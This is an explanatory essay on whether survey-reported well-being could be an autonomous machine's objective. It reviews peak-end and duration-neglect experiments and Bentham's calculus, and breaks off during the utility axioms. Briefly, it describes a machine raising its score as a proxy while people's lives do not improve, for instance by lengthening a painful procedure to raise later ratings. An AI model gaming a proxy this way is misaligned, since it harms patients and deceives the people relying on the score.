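# Experienced Utility, Decision Utility and Self-Report: Can Measured Well-Being Be a Machine's Objective?

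## The proposal to make reported well-being a machine's objective

An autonomous system is a machine that selects its own actions without a person spelling out each step, such as a household robot, a self-driving car or a software agent. Its designers have to give it some way of telling better results from worse, and they usually use an objective function, a quantity that they build or train the system to make as large as possible. Choosing this quantity is harder for a machine that works among people than for a chess program, because the rules of chess settle who has won. One proposal is that such a machine should serve people's well-being, in the sense of how good or bad their experience feels to them, and that well-being should be measured by asking them. People would fill in a questionnaire (for instance, one of the health surveys that hospitals and statisticians already use), a formula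 would turn their answers into a score, and the machine would act to raise the score.

The idea that pleasure and pain are what count is old in moral philosophy, and psychologists have spent decades on ways to measure them. The proposal to make that measurement a machine's goal is newer.

### Why a machine needs an objective function

Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018), in *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, regard writing a rule for every situation as unfeasible, because the number of pairings of a situation with a possible action would become unmanageable. A machine that registers only thirty yes-or-no facts about its surroundings can distinguish more than a billion situations, and each further fact doubles the number. Rules also conflict. Elands, Huizing and colleagues, who write about military machines for the Dutch research organisation TNO, point out in *Governing ethical and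 effective behaviour intelligent systems* that only a trade-off between the utilities of the actions can resolve such conflicts.

They propose a "goal function" instead, which is an objective function under another name. Their example is a vehicle that has to take a passenger from A to B while serving several goals at once: travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety. In the simplest form, each goal gets a weight and the function adds them up:

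U = w₁ · (short travel time) + w₂ · comfort + w₃ · (low environmental impact) + w₄ · safety

The vehicle estimates the present state of the world, predicts how each available course of action would change it, computes U for the predicted results and carries out the action that scores best. Since results are uncertain, it has to combine the possible results of an action into one figure, most often by averaging them according to their probability:

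EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) · U(s′)

Here a is an action, s′ a state of the world that might follow, and P(s′ | a) the probability that it does. Elands and colleagues also mention the cautious alternative of ranking actions by their worst possible result. The vehicle slows down at a particular corner because of the weights, not because a programmer told it to slow down there. With other weights it would act differently in the same traffic, so the choice of function matters a great deal.

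The proposal usually has the machine maximise well-being, which is also a design choice. The journal comment *Fully Autonomous AI* describes a tradition in artificial intelligence in which a goal is something to reach, so a machine might aim to make enough paper clips rather than as many as possible. A machine that only had to keep everyone's well-being above some level would do less to raise its measure than one that had to increase it without limit.

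Some things that matter cannot be measured directly, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity used in their place. Elands and colleagues note that military commanders who have not quantified the link between actions and mission goals often count sorties and munitions, which measure effort rather than effect. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* calls the design of objectives that lead to desirable behaviour "reward engineering", and singles out constructs that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, as a particular difficulty. Felt well-being is another such construct, so the reported score, the number obtained from a person's answers, would be a proxy for it.

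### Two meanings of "utility"

The U in these formulas stands for "utility", a word whose meaning has changed since Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, made it the centre of his ethics in 1789. The textbook chapter *Utilitarianism* quotes his definition of utility as the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" or to prevent their opposites. Bentham called pain and pleasure "two sovereign masters". He held that they determine both what people do and what people ought to do, though the second claim does not follow from the first.

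Economists kept this usage through the nineteenth century and then gradually gave it up. In modern economics, the utility of an outcome is its weight in a person's decisions. Observers infer this weight from the person's choices and also use it to explain them. If someone regularly takes a pear over an apple at the same price, the pear has more utility for them, regardless of how either fruit tastes. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gave the two concepts the names still in use. Experienced utility, which was Bentham's subject, is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is while a person is having it, and decision utility is the weight of an outcome in choice.

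Economists had two standard arguments for dropping experience. They held that nobody can observe or measure another person's feelings, and that nobody needs to, because a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose whatever brings them, so choices already contain all the information. The mathematics was also attractive. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, one can describe that person as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* notes that a preference ordering seemed more rigorous than an arbitrary number for the intensity of happiness. But the theorem fixes the function only up to a positive affine transformation: if u describes a person's choices, 10u + 7 describes them equally well. The numbers therefore have no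 natural zero or unit, and they don't show whether one person's gain exceeds another's loss. They need not represent happiness at all, although the economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that they do once one allows for people's limited ability to tell experiences apart.

Kahneman and colleagues rejected both of the economists' arguments. On measurement, they replied that loudness and felt temperature are just as private as pleasure, yet psychologists measure them routinely. When experimenters vary the sweetness of a drink or the strength of an electric shock, people's ratings of pleasure or pain change in an orderly way, and the curve has a similar shape across people. Pleasure and distress also meet at a recognisable neutral point, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", which gives the scale a natural zero. This is good evidence that the ratings carry information about feeling, but weaker evidence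 that a given rating stands for the same intensity in everybody, since two curves can have the same shape and different heights.

They described a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he removes the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters and keeps using both. His decision utilities for the two are equal, although his experienced utilities differ greatly. The paper's more important claim is that people with normal memories also make choices that fail to maximise their own experienced utility.

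Their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already designated experience as a relevant criterion, which they say is not the case for all human outcomes. This restriction matters a good deal for machines. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, asks when such a judgement would be justified. One of his two conditions is comprehensiveness, meaning that the measurement leaves out no relevant aspect.

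### From goal functions to measured well-being

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) was an early proposal to give a machine Bentham's utility instead of the economists'. It sketched a household robot in three versions. The first, Utilibot 1.0, looks after its owner's physical health. It reads heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and oxygen level from a wearable monitor and scores them from −1000 (death) to +1000 (optimal vital signs). A lethal body temperature of 108°F or more counts as −1000, and a high fever of 104°F might count as −800. Before mopping the kitchen, the robot has to link a wet floor with the probability of a fall, and a fall with its negative utility. It then picks a time when its owner is unlikely to walk through.

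Utilibot 2.0 would go beyond injury and survival. Cloos defines its utility as pleasure and pain, following Bentham, and takes the term "experienced utility" from Kahneman. The owner would fill in a questionnaire about their health as they experience it, such as the RAND 36-item health survey. Version 3.0 would add a second person. Cloos outlines this use of reported well-being in only a few sentences and gives no formula for turning answers into utilities. For vital signs, he could argue that the scale is not arbitrary, because human physiology determines what a healthy blood pressure is. Pleasure has no equally obvious reference point, and a survey of functional health may not measure pleasure.

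Werkhoven and colleagues argue more generally that, since designers cannot foresee every situation, humans take on the new role of supplying the machine with goal functions that specify the utility of every possible outcome of its actions. In their abstract, they write that such a function may include rules, norms, constraints and moral values, but they do not mention well-being or health surveys. The paper therefore supports the claim that somebody must write down a utility function, but its abstract should not be cited as support for putting questionnaire scores in that function.

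Leon Kester, one of its three authors, developed the idea further with Nadisha-Marie Aliman of Utrecht University. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, describe "ethical goal functions" as explicit utility functions that society itself writes, with help from science, and revises at intervals, much as a democracy holds elections. The functions are cardinal, meaning that the distances between their values matter as well as the order. Aliman and Kester contrast this with the more common approach, in which a machine infers what people value from their behavior.

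To define a machine's objective function, *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) adapts Bentham's principle, which judges an action by its tendency to increase or diminish happiness. It replaces "happiness" with a scientific measure of whatever final goal society adopts, and gives well-being as an example of a reasonable goal. The paper cites several measures from psychology, including subjective well-being (frequent positive feeling, infrequent negative feeling and satisfaction with life) and Kahneman's "objective happiness". Psychologists obtain measures of this sort largely by asking people.

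Aliman and Kester also explain why they would not rely only on people's observed choices. Those choices would be enough if people were rational and already acted to increase their own well-being. Cognitive biases make that doubtful, so a function fitted to choices may miss how people experience the outcomes. Nobody can measure in advance how a future event will feel, so Aliman and Kester instead use predicted utility, which is people's beliefs about how they would experience a scenario. Because people also predict this badly, Aliman and Kester suggest first letting them try out possible futures in virtual reality.

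The proposal is further from Bentham than it looks. It would replace U(s′), a value for the resulting state, with U<sub>x</sub>(s, a, s′), the value that a particular person x gives to the whole passage from a starting state s through an action a to the result. The function therefore includes the feelings of the people doing the evaluating, so a plan that would horrify them today cannot score well merely because the people alive at the end of it are content. This is meant to guard against machines that follow only the letter of an instruction such as "make us happy". It also means that the machine would serve more than experienced well-being.

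Later work from the same circle moved back towards choice. In December 2025 Gros, Kester and colleagues, in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, presented what they describe as the first empirical version of such a function. They showed 89 Dutch students 24 traffic dilemmas and had them pick among possible actions of an automated vehicle. The actions differed in six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, legality, environmental harm and "fair innings" (whether a victim had had the chance of a full life). A standard statistical model then found the weights β that best explained the picks. The model gives each option i a value and turns the values into probabilities of choice:

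V<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> β<sub>k</sub> · x<sub>ik</sub>  and  P(i) = exp(V<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(V<sub>j</sub>)

where x<sub>ik</sub> is the level of attribute k in option i. The fitted model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly. Those weights are decision utilities, and hypothetical ones. Gros and colleagues prefer choices to direct ratings because people often struggle to say what they really prefer, which is close to the reverse of the worry that Aliman and Kester had about choices. Both worries may be right.

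A system can also use questionnaires without being Benthamite. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* reports on engineers who derive a robot's objective partly from surveys, but those surveys ask people how they want the robot to behave, not how they feel. Van der Maden's dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Designing Positive AI* (2024), does aim at measured well-being. It treats assessments of well-being as a system's "sensors" and the interventions that respond to them as its "actuators", and joins the two in a loop. In its main case study, the results of well-being surveys guided what a university did for its students and staff, so people still decided how to act on the scores.

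### The argument in four premises

None of these authors sets out the whole case for reported well-being as an objective function. The following is a reconstruction of what somebody who wanted to defend it would have to hold:

1. The quality of a person's experience is what the machine should serve. If this is false, a machine with a perfect measure of experience would still pursue the wrong thing, or only part of the right one.
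2. People's answers to a questionnaire track the quality of their experience. If they do not, the machine will work to improve something else, such as physical mobility or the respondent's mood on the day.
3. The answers can be compared and added, across the moments of one life and across different people. If they cannot, there is no total to maximise, and no fact about whether two points for one person outweigh one point for another.
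4. The answers go on tracking experience once a machine acts to raise them. If they stop doing so, a survey that was sound as a measurement becomes unsound as a target, and the score can climb while people's lives get no better.

Therefore the machine should take the sum of the reported scores as its objective function.

The argument needs all four premises. A more modest proposal would make reported well-being one weighted term among several, like passenger comfort in the vehicle example. That would only require experience to be one of the things that matter, but the other three premises would still have to hold for that term, at least roughly.

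The support for these premises is uneven. Kahneman and colleagues explicitly decline to assert that experience is always the right criterion, and their case for measurement concerns immediate reports of sensations, not general questionnaires about health. Cloos uses game theory when he adds the second person to Utilibot 3.0, but game theory takes each party's utilities as given and does not supply a common unit for them. The evidence for the premise about targets is orderly ratings of sugar solutions and electric shocks, which come from laboratories where nobody was trying to push the ratings up. In *Determining the objective (function)*, Conitzer tells his students that simple objectives are good in the lab but have unintended side effects in reality, and a single questionnaire score is a very simple objective.

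## How experience, memory, prediction and choice come apart

To answer a survey question about the past four weeks, a respondent has to look back over several hundred waking hours and sum them up in one number. The second premise in the argument for using such numbers, that answers track experience, therefore depends partly on how well people can judge their own past. Memory also matters if a machine observes people's choices instead of asking them questions, because people choose largely by what they remember. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested how well memory matches experience and how it affects choice, mostly by exposing people to mild discomfort and questioning them afterwards.

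### Several utilities for one episode

Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a single moment, which corresponds to what Bentham called the intensity of a pleasure. Most things people care about last longer than a moment, so the 1997 paper deals mainly with "temporally extended outcomes", such as a medical procedure, or a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of slides and stories. One such outcome can have several utilities, which may differ. The last column of the table applies the definitions to the amnesiac with the two toasters.

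| Kind of utility | What it is | How an observer obtains it | The toaster that gives a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | How good or bad one moment feels | A report at that moment, or physiological signs such as small facial movements | Strongly negative as he takes out the toast |
| Remembered | A judgement, looking back, of a whole episode | A rating or ranking afterwards | None by the next morning |
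| Predicted | A belief about how a future episode will feel | A question beforehand | The same as for the normal toaster |
| Decision | The weight of the episode in choice | Choices, or the price a person would pay | The same as for the normal toaster |
| Total | The value of the whole episode, computed from its moments by a stated rule | Instant utility throughout the episode, plus the rule | Lower than for the normal toaster |

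Total utility differs from the others because nobody feels or reports it. It is a normative quantity whose value depends on the rule for combining moments, which the next section discusses. The experiments below require only a weak rule, which Kahneman and colleagues call temporal monotonicity. Under this rule, adding pain to the end of an episode cannot make the episode better, and adding pleasure cannot make it worse.

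The amnesiac goes wrong because experience normally affects choice through memory, and he has none. Other people remember something of an episode, but biology gives us a reason to expect their memories to be selective. Pleasure and pain regulate what an animal is doing now. Salt tastes better to an animal that is short of sodium, and food stops being pleasant once it has eaten enough. Memory instead helps determine whether the animal approaches or avoids the same situation next time, and a rough record may be enough for that. In a 1954 experiment that the 1997 paper cites, rats that had received repeated electric shocks showed more fear if the shocks had been stronger, but not if they had been longer.

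### The peak-end rule

Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in people. They showed subjects sixteen short, plotless films, half pleasant (a coral reef, for instance) and half unpleasant (an amputation). Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about 120 seconds, with much the same content, and each subject saw the short version of half the films and the long version of the rest. While watching, subjects moved a sliding knob to show how they felt from moment to moment. Afterwards they rated how much pleasure or discomfort each film had given them overall.

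Kahneman and colleagues found that the average of subjects' feelings at the most intense moment and the last moment predicted these overall ratings well, with mean correlations of .77 for the pleasant films and .69 for the unpleasant ones. After they controlled for this average, the correlation between the rating and the film's length was .06 for pleasant films and −.02 for unpleasant ones. Subjects might have taken "overall" to mean their strongest feeling during the film, so a second experiment asked subjects to rank the unpleasant clips for a videotape that was supposed to cause future viewers as little unpleasantness as possible. Length had no effect on these rankings either, even though a longer clip of an amputation would be an obvious one to leave out.

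Written as a formula, the peak-end rule is:

R ≈ (u<sub>peak</sub> + u<sub>end</sub>) / 2

Here R is the remembered utility of the episode, u<sub>peak</sub> its most extreme instant utility and u<sub>end</sub> the instant utility near its end. The episode's length does not appear in the formula, and psychologists call this lack of influence duration neglect. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study that shows how the rule can break temporal monotonicity. Subjects read series of discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less bad than the series 2-5-8. The first series adds five minutes of discomfort to the second, so its sum is higher (19 against 15). But its peak-end average is (8 + 4)/2 = 6, compared with (8 + 8)/2 = 8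 for the shorter series.

Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman then studied the same question in patients at a Toronto hospital who were having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount of pain. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The later rating correlated .67 with the peak-end average and .03 with duration.

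Rating discomfort every minute might itself draw patients' attention to the worst and last moments, so the researchers dropped the requirement for 53 patients and had an observer estimate their discomfort instead. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates still correlated .71 with what the patients said afterwards. The physicians judged much as the patients did. Their answers about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were almost uncorrelated with how long the procedure had lasted (.05).

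### Choosing the longer pain

A biased memory does little harm if people correct for it when they choose. To test whether they do, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 male students at the University of California hold their hands in cold water. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenter, without telling him, let the temperature rise to about 15°C, which is still unpleasant but less so. Half the students had the long trial first. Each student later chose which trial to repeat.

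Twenty-two of the 32 participants (69%) chose the long trial. If people maximised experienced utility, the expected number would be zero, because the long trial included all the pain of the short one and more. The usual statistical test instead compares the result with an even split, and by that standard it is significant but not overwhelming.

The students' ratings and choices fit the peak-end rule. Students rated their discomfort during the trials on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, it fell by at least two points in the last half-minute of the long trial, on average from 8.5 to 4.4. If 8.5 was also roughly their peak, the rule gives about 8.5 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, and 17 of these 21 chose the long trial. The other eleven felt little or no relief as the water warmed, so the rule gives nearly the same value for both trials, and five of them chose the long one.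 In a replication without ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 new subjects preferred the long trial.

The students did not seem to have a good reason for their choice. They did not seem to want to prove their endurance, since all of them pulled their hand out as soon as they could. Relief does not seem to explain the choice either, since it was stronger after the short trial. Most students also knew which trial had lasted longer, but they did not use this information when choosing. One muttered after comparing the trials, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Students' choices were closely related to how much overall discomfort they remembered from a trial (a correlation of .80), but only weakly related to how long they thought it had lasted (.16).

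In a later experiment, subjects heard ten seconds of an unpleasant sound at 78 decibels, and also the same sound followed by four quieter seconds at 66 decibels. They tended to choose to hear the longer version again, and this tendency did not disappear with practice over a series of ten decisions.

### A randomised trial in a hospital

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried to put the effect to medical use. Colonoscopy can catch bowel cancer early, but only if patients are willing to come back. For a random half of the 682 outpatients in the trial, the doctor left the tip of the instrument at rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what had come before. Doctors opened a sealed envelope showing the patient's group only at the final stage, so they could not treat the earlier stages differently.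 The patients never learned which group they were in.

The longer procedure lasted 27.6 minutes on average, and the other lasted 26.8. Pain over the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the group with the longer procedure and 2.5 in the other. Afterwards, the first group rated the total discomfort at 4.4 and the second at 4.9. The half-point improvement is small, but it is about what the peak-end rule predicts. Peak pain was close to 8 in both groups, so averaging each group's mean peak and mean final pain gives about 4.9 and 5.3.

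The trial is weaker evidence for the peak-end rule than this suggests. Adding a minute of mild pain lowers the average pain of an episode as well as the pain at its end, so a patient who judged by the average would also remember the longer procedure more favourably. Across the patients, average pain correlated more strongly with the later rating (.56) than peak pain (.44) or final pain (.33) did, although Redelmeier and colleagues give no figure for peak and final pain combined. Duration again barely correlated with the rating (.10). The evidence that people neglect duration therefore looks stronger than the evidence that they attend to the peak and the end in particular.

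Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the patients who had the longer procedure returned for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. When the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the longer procedure (confidence interval 2% to 96%, P = .038). The adjustment makes some sense, because patients with an earlier colonoscopy or an abnormal finding were more likely to return, and the longer-procedure group happened to include fewer of them. But the researchers chose these three factors because they turned out to predict returning, and the interval almost reaches zero, so an effect on behaviour is plausible but little more than that.

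Patients' memory of the pain during their colonoscopy predicted whether they came back, but the pain they reported at the time was not a significant predictor. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad.

Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that doctors who lengthen a painful procedure without telling the patient fail to respect the patient's autonomy, since patients would probably consider extra pain with no immediate clinical benefit significant. Telling them might remove the effect, and Armitage calls for research on whether it would. He also describes the return rates as significantly higher, which is true only after the adjustment. A machine whose objective function was the patient's rating after the procedure could also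 lengthen it, and its objective function would include no penalty for the extra minute.

### How far the rule reaches

Kahneman and colleagues caution that the episodes they studied were short, that the subjects were passive, and that no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. In their 1993 paper, they add that duration may well matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than expected, and that hope may not count in memory once it has ended in disappointment.

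Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from the research that followed. They found a correlation of .58 (confidence interval .49 to .66) between the peak-end average and later evaluations, and essentially no effect of duration. They present this as strong support for the peak-end rule, but the plain average of all moments predicted later evaluations about equally well. Peaks and endings tend to be high when the average is high, so each correlation partly reflects the other. To show that people give the peak and the end too much weight, a study has to hold the average constant.

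In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) studied 1,889 people in Germany and Poland in everyday life. Participants reported how happy they felt four or five times a day for four weeks, and then looked back. The average of a person's momentary reports explained 46% of the variation in answers to the statement "In general, I feel happy". Adding the person's happiest and last moments raised this to only 48%, though both additions were statistically significant.

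The wording of the question made a difference. When the researchers asked participants to estimate their average response over the four weeks, the answers followed the real average more closely, and the single best and last moments had no detectable influence. When Scharbert and colleagues looked at the best and last days or weeks instead of moments, some effects reappeared, and in total 10 of the 18 effects they tested were significant. They also found a distortion unrelated to peaks and endings. Participants remembered being somewhat happier and considerably more anxious over the four weeks than they had reported at the time.

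Research on single days has had similar results. Neubauer and colleagues (2020), in *How was your day?*, found that end-of-day ratings agreed fairly well with the average of ratings made during the day, although memories of bad feeling were slightly biased towards its worst and most recent moments. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarises a study of three national samples in which the average feeling over a day, weighted by how long each activity lasted, best predicted how people judged the day, while endings hardly mattered. The same review reports that peaks and endings predict evaluations mainly over short intervals. Somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, people begin to rely more on what they know about that kind of event in general. A question about the past month falls roughly within this transition.

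The peak-end rule may not hold for small pleasures. An earlier study found that children who received a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum were less satisfied than children who received only the chocolate. Mah and Bernstein thought that study too small to be reliable, so in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) they repeated it with larger groups, totalling 988 people across three experiments. In the first, people who got a Mars bar rated their satisfaction at 5.72 out of 7, and those who got a Mars bar and then a lollipop rated it at 5.76. The data favoured the absence of a peak-end effect by about twelve to one. Receiving a sweet is a brief experience, and the participants rated it immediately, so memory had little opportunity to distort their ratings. The result limits the scope of the rule but doesn't count against the experiments on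 pain.

A survey with a fixed window, such as the past four weeks, avoids the worst of duration neglect because the window is the same length for everybody. Respondents only have to judge how good the period was on average, which people do reasonably well. Duration neglect is a bigger problem when episodes differ in length, as illnesses and treatments do. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then combining the two answers.

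### Predicting how things will feel

The proposal by Aliman and Kester in the previous section would build a machine's utility function from predicted utility, but the evidence in the 1997 paper suggests that people predict it poorly. In two experiments, people could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of daily exposure. People generally do not know how much familiarity alone increases enjoyment. Most are also surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not particularly happy.

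Kahneman and colleagues explain prediction much as they explain memory. People remember an episode by using a few selected moments as a proxy for the whole, and they predict a long-lasting state by using the transition into it. For example, when asked about life as a paraplegic, they picture the accident and the first weeks, which are terrible.

The best-known finding of later research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings, is that people overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues, assistant professors expected that getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post, would make a large difference to their happiness for several years. Former assistant professors were about equally happy whether or not they had received it. The predictions and the outcomes came from different people,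 so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap, but other studies have followed the same people through elections and examinations.

Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that part of the effect comes from the questions. For example, researchers ask people before an election how they will feel in general afterwards, and most people take this to mean how they will feel when they think about the election. After the election, the researchers ask about feelings in general without mentioning it, and people report their ordinary mood. When Levine and colleagues asked about feelings towards the event both times, people predicted the intensity of those feelings quite accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error also appears in studies without this flaw.

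Even if Levine and colleagues are right, their result gives a designer limited reassurance, because experienced utility covers all of a person's hours, including the many in which they are not thinking about the election. People who accurately predict how they will feel about an event may still misjudge how much it will change their lives, unless the question makes clear which of the two the designer wants to know.

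### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that "wanting" a reward can diverge from "liking" it, even without any mistake about how the reward felt or will feel. "Liking" is the pleasure of a reward when it arrives, and "wanting" is the pull that the reward or a sign of it exerts on behaviour. The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly different brain systems, and experimenters can change one without changing the other.

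Much of the evidence comes from rats. A rat that tastes sugar licks its lips, and a rat that tastes something bitter gapes and shakes its head. Human babies make similar faces, so Berridge uses these reactions as a measure of liking. When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine (a chemical messenger) in certain parts of a rat's brain, the animal stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. Yet it still licked its lips normally when they put sugar in its mouth. Electrical stimulation of the brain made other rats eat more without showing more signs of liking the food.

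Berridge and Terry Robinson apply the distinction to addiction. On their account, repeated use of a drug sensitises the system behind wanting, so that the drug, or even the sight of a syringe, attracts the addict more and more while the pleasure stays the same or declines. An addict may know that the next dose will disappoint and take it anyway. Kahneman and colleagues had suspected that some addicts show duration neglect, remembering brief, intense pleasure and giving little weight to long periods of mild misery. That might explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction, but it does not explain why others hate theirs and continue.

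The inference from rats to people needs care, since a facial reaction shows that an animal responds to sweetness but not what, if anything, it feels. Still, if Berridge is right, better information would not always make decision utility match experienced utility. A machine that learned people's goals from what they repeatedly seek could learn what they want in his sense, including things they no longer enjoy.

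### Calling a choice a mistake

These findings weaken the argument that people's choices should be left alone because people generally know what is good for them. Kahneman and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean to support paternalism. They think the value of freedom, and the risk that those with power over others will abuse it, are better reasons for restraint than an assumption of rationality that experiments can refute. How often that assumption fails outside the laboratory is a separate question, and they expect it to be a good approximation in many situations.

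The students in the cold-water experiment may not have made a mistake. People live with their memories, as the evenings of safari slides show, so someone could sensibly accept thirty seconds of mild discomfort for a better memory. A patient who returns for a colonoscopy because the last one ended gently may live longer as a result. Kahneman and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it for their own subjects, who gave no sign of having made such a trade-off. Still, an observer who stops measuring when the hand comes out of the water can judge a choice to be wrong even though it was right over a longer period.

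The strongest reason for calling the students' choice a mistake comes from people's own preferences. The 1997 paper mentions unpublished experiments in which subjects saw descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, and almost all chose the short one. A Benthamite will say that the students chose more pain than they needed to, and someone who thinks satisfied preferences are what count can say that they chose against what they would have preferred with both trials clearly in view. Since both views count the choice as a mistake, the cold-water experiment doesn't favour either view and gives no reason to make experience a machine's objective.

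## Adding moments into a total: Bentham's calculus and its modern axioms

Whether the longer cold-water trial was worse depends on how one adds up pain. Its average moment hurt less than that of the shorter trial, so anyone who calls it worse has to count duration as well as intensity. A machine that maximised experienced utility would need an explicit rule for this, because almost everything it did would affect people for longer than a moment. Bentham proposed such a rule in 1789. In 1997 Kahneman and colleagues worked out which assumptions would justify such a sum, and critics have since attacked some of those assumptions.

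### Bentham's seven circumstances

Bentham set out his rule, which later writers named the felicific calculus, in one short chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He wrote it for legislators, who in his view use pleasures and pains as instruments and so need to know what each is worth. That worth depends on seven circumstances.

| Circumstance | Meaning | What it contributes to the sum |
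|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong the pleasure or pain is | The size of the term at each moment |
| Duration | How long it lasts | More moments at that size |
| Certainty | How likely it is | A weight, so that an unlikely pleasure counts for less |
| Propinquity | How soon it comes | A weight in favour of what is near |
| Fecundity | The chance that more of the same kind follows | Further terms with the same sign |
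| Purity | The chance that the opposite kind does not follow | Fewer later terms with the opposite sign |
| Extent | How many people it affects | A separate sum for each person |

Bentham points out that fecundity and purity strictly belong to the act that causes a pleasure, not to the pleasure itself. An evening of heavy drinking may be as pleasant as an evening at the theatre, but it is less pure because a headache is likely to follow.

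To judge an act, one starts with a person whom it affects directly, lists the pleasures and pains that it produces at first and those that come later, and strikes a balance. One then does the same for everybody else concerned and adds up the balances. In modern notation, the procedure might look like this:

V = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>ij</sub> · d<sub>ij</sub> · I<sub>ij</sub> · T<sub>ij</sub>

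Here i indexes people and j indexes each person's pleasures and pains, including the later ones. p is probability, d is a discount for remoteness, I is intensity (negative for pains) and T is duration. The formula is a reconstruction, since Bentham wrote none and did not tell his readers to multiply the circumstances together. He expected people to keep the procedure in view, but not to go through all of it before every decision.

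He also gave no unit for intensity, which is a bigger problem. To show that people already reason his way, Bentham pointed to the price of land, which depends on how long the owner will have it, how certain he is to get it and how soon. He says buyers ignore the intensity of the pleasures the land will bring because it depends on what each owner does with it. His example therefore covers only time and probability, and omits the one quantity that requires a measure of feeling.

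### Edgeworth's instrument

The economist Francis Edgeworth tried to supply the missing unit. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he imagined "an ideally perfect instrument" that would register the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment and draw it as a curve. A person's happiness between two dates t₀ and t₁ would be the area between this curve and the zero line:

H = ∫ u(t) dt, from t₀ to t₁

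His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he treated all such increases as equal. He reasoned that if somebody preferred one barely noticeable increase to another, the preferred one would have to be more pleasant, and would then contain at least two noticeable steps. He conceded that this was not a proof, and compared it to the principle in probability theory that cases count as equally likely when we see no difference between them.

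Edgeworth was also unsure whether clock time was the right measure of duration. Thoughts run faster at some times than at others, so one hour might contain more experience than another with the same level of pleasure, and the curve would need a third dimension. He suspected that people already combine pace and intensity when they judge how pleasant a state is, which would make the correction unimportant.

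Nobody has built the instrument, but Kahneman and colleagues think that continuous ratings, and studies in which a beeper prompts people to record how they feel, have brought measurement closer to it. They themselves set out the conditions under which the area under the curve is the right total. They suggest that economists can read this total as the objective function of a benevolent social planner, which is close to the role it would have in a machine.

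### Four axioms and two theorems

The analysis in Kahneman and colleagues deals with utility profiles. A profile is the curve of a person's instant utility during an episode, and one can join two profiles end to end even if days separated the episodes. Zero again stands for neutral experience. There are four axioms:

1. Neutral periods change nothing. Adding a stretch of neutral experience to a profile leaves its total utility the same. This allows comparisons between episodes of different lengths, because one can pad out the shorter one with neutral time.
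2. Monotonicity in instant utility. Raising instant utility at any point never lowers the total. If somebody feels better for five minutes and no worse at any other time, the episode as a whole has not become worse.
3. Monotonicity in total utility. Replacing one part of a joined profile with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. A better morning makes a better day, whatever the afternoon is like, as long as the afternoon feels the same either way.
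4. Cardinality of instant utility. If instant utility rises by the same amount, for the same length of time, in two profiles, their ranking stays the same. Two points for ten minutes therefore count equally whether the person was in agony or already content.

The two theorems say which sums these axioms permit. Write f ≽ g for "profile f has at least as much total utility as profile g". Given some technical conditions, such as continuity, the first three axioms hold if and only if there is a value function v, which never decreases and for which v(0) = 0, such that:

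Theorem 1: f ≽ g exactly when ∫ v(f(t)) dt ≥ ∫ v(g(t)) dt

The axioms on neutral periods, instant utility and cardinality hold if and only if the plain area gives the ranking:

Theorem 2: f ≽ g exactly when ∫ f(t) dt ≥ ∫ g(t) dt

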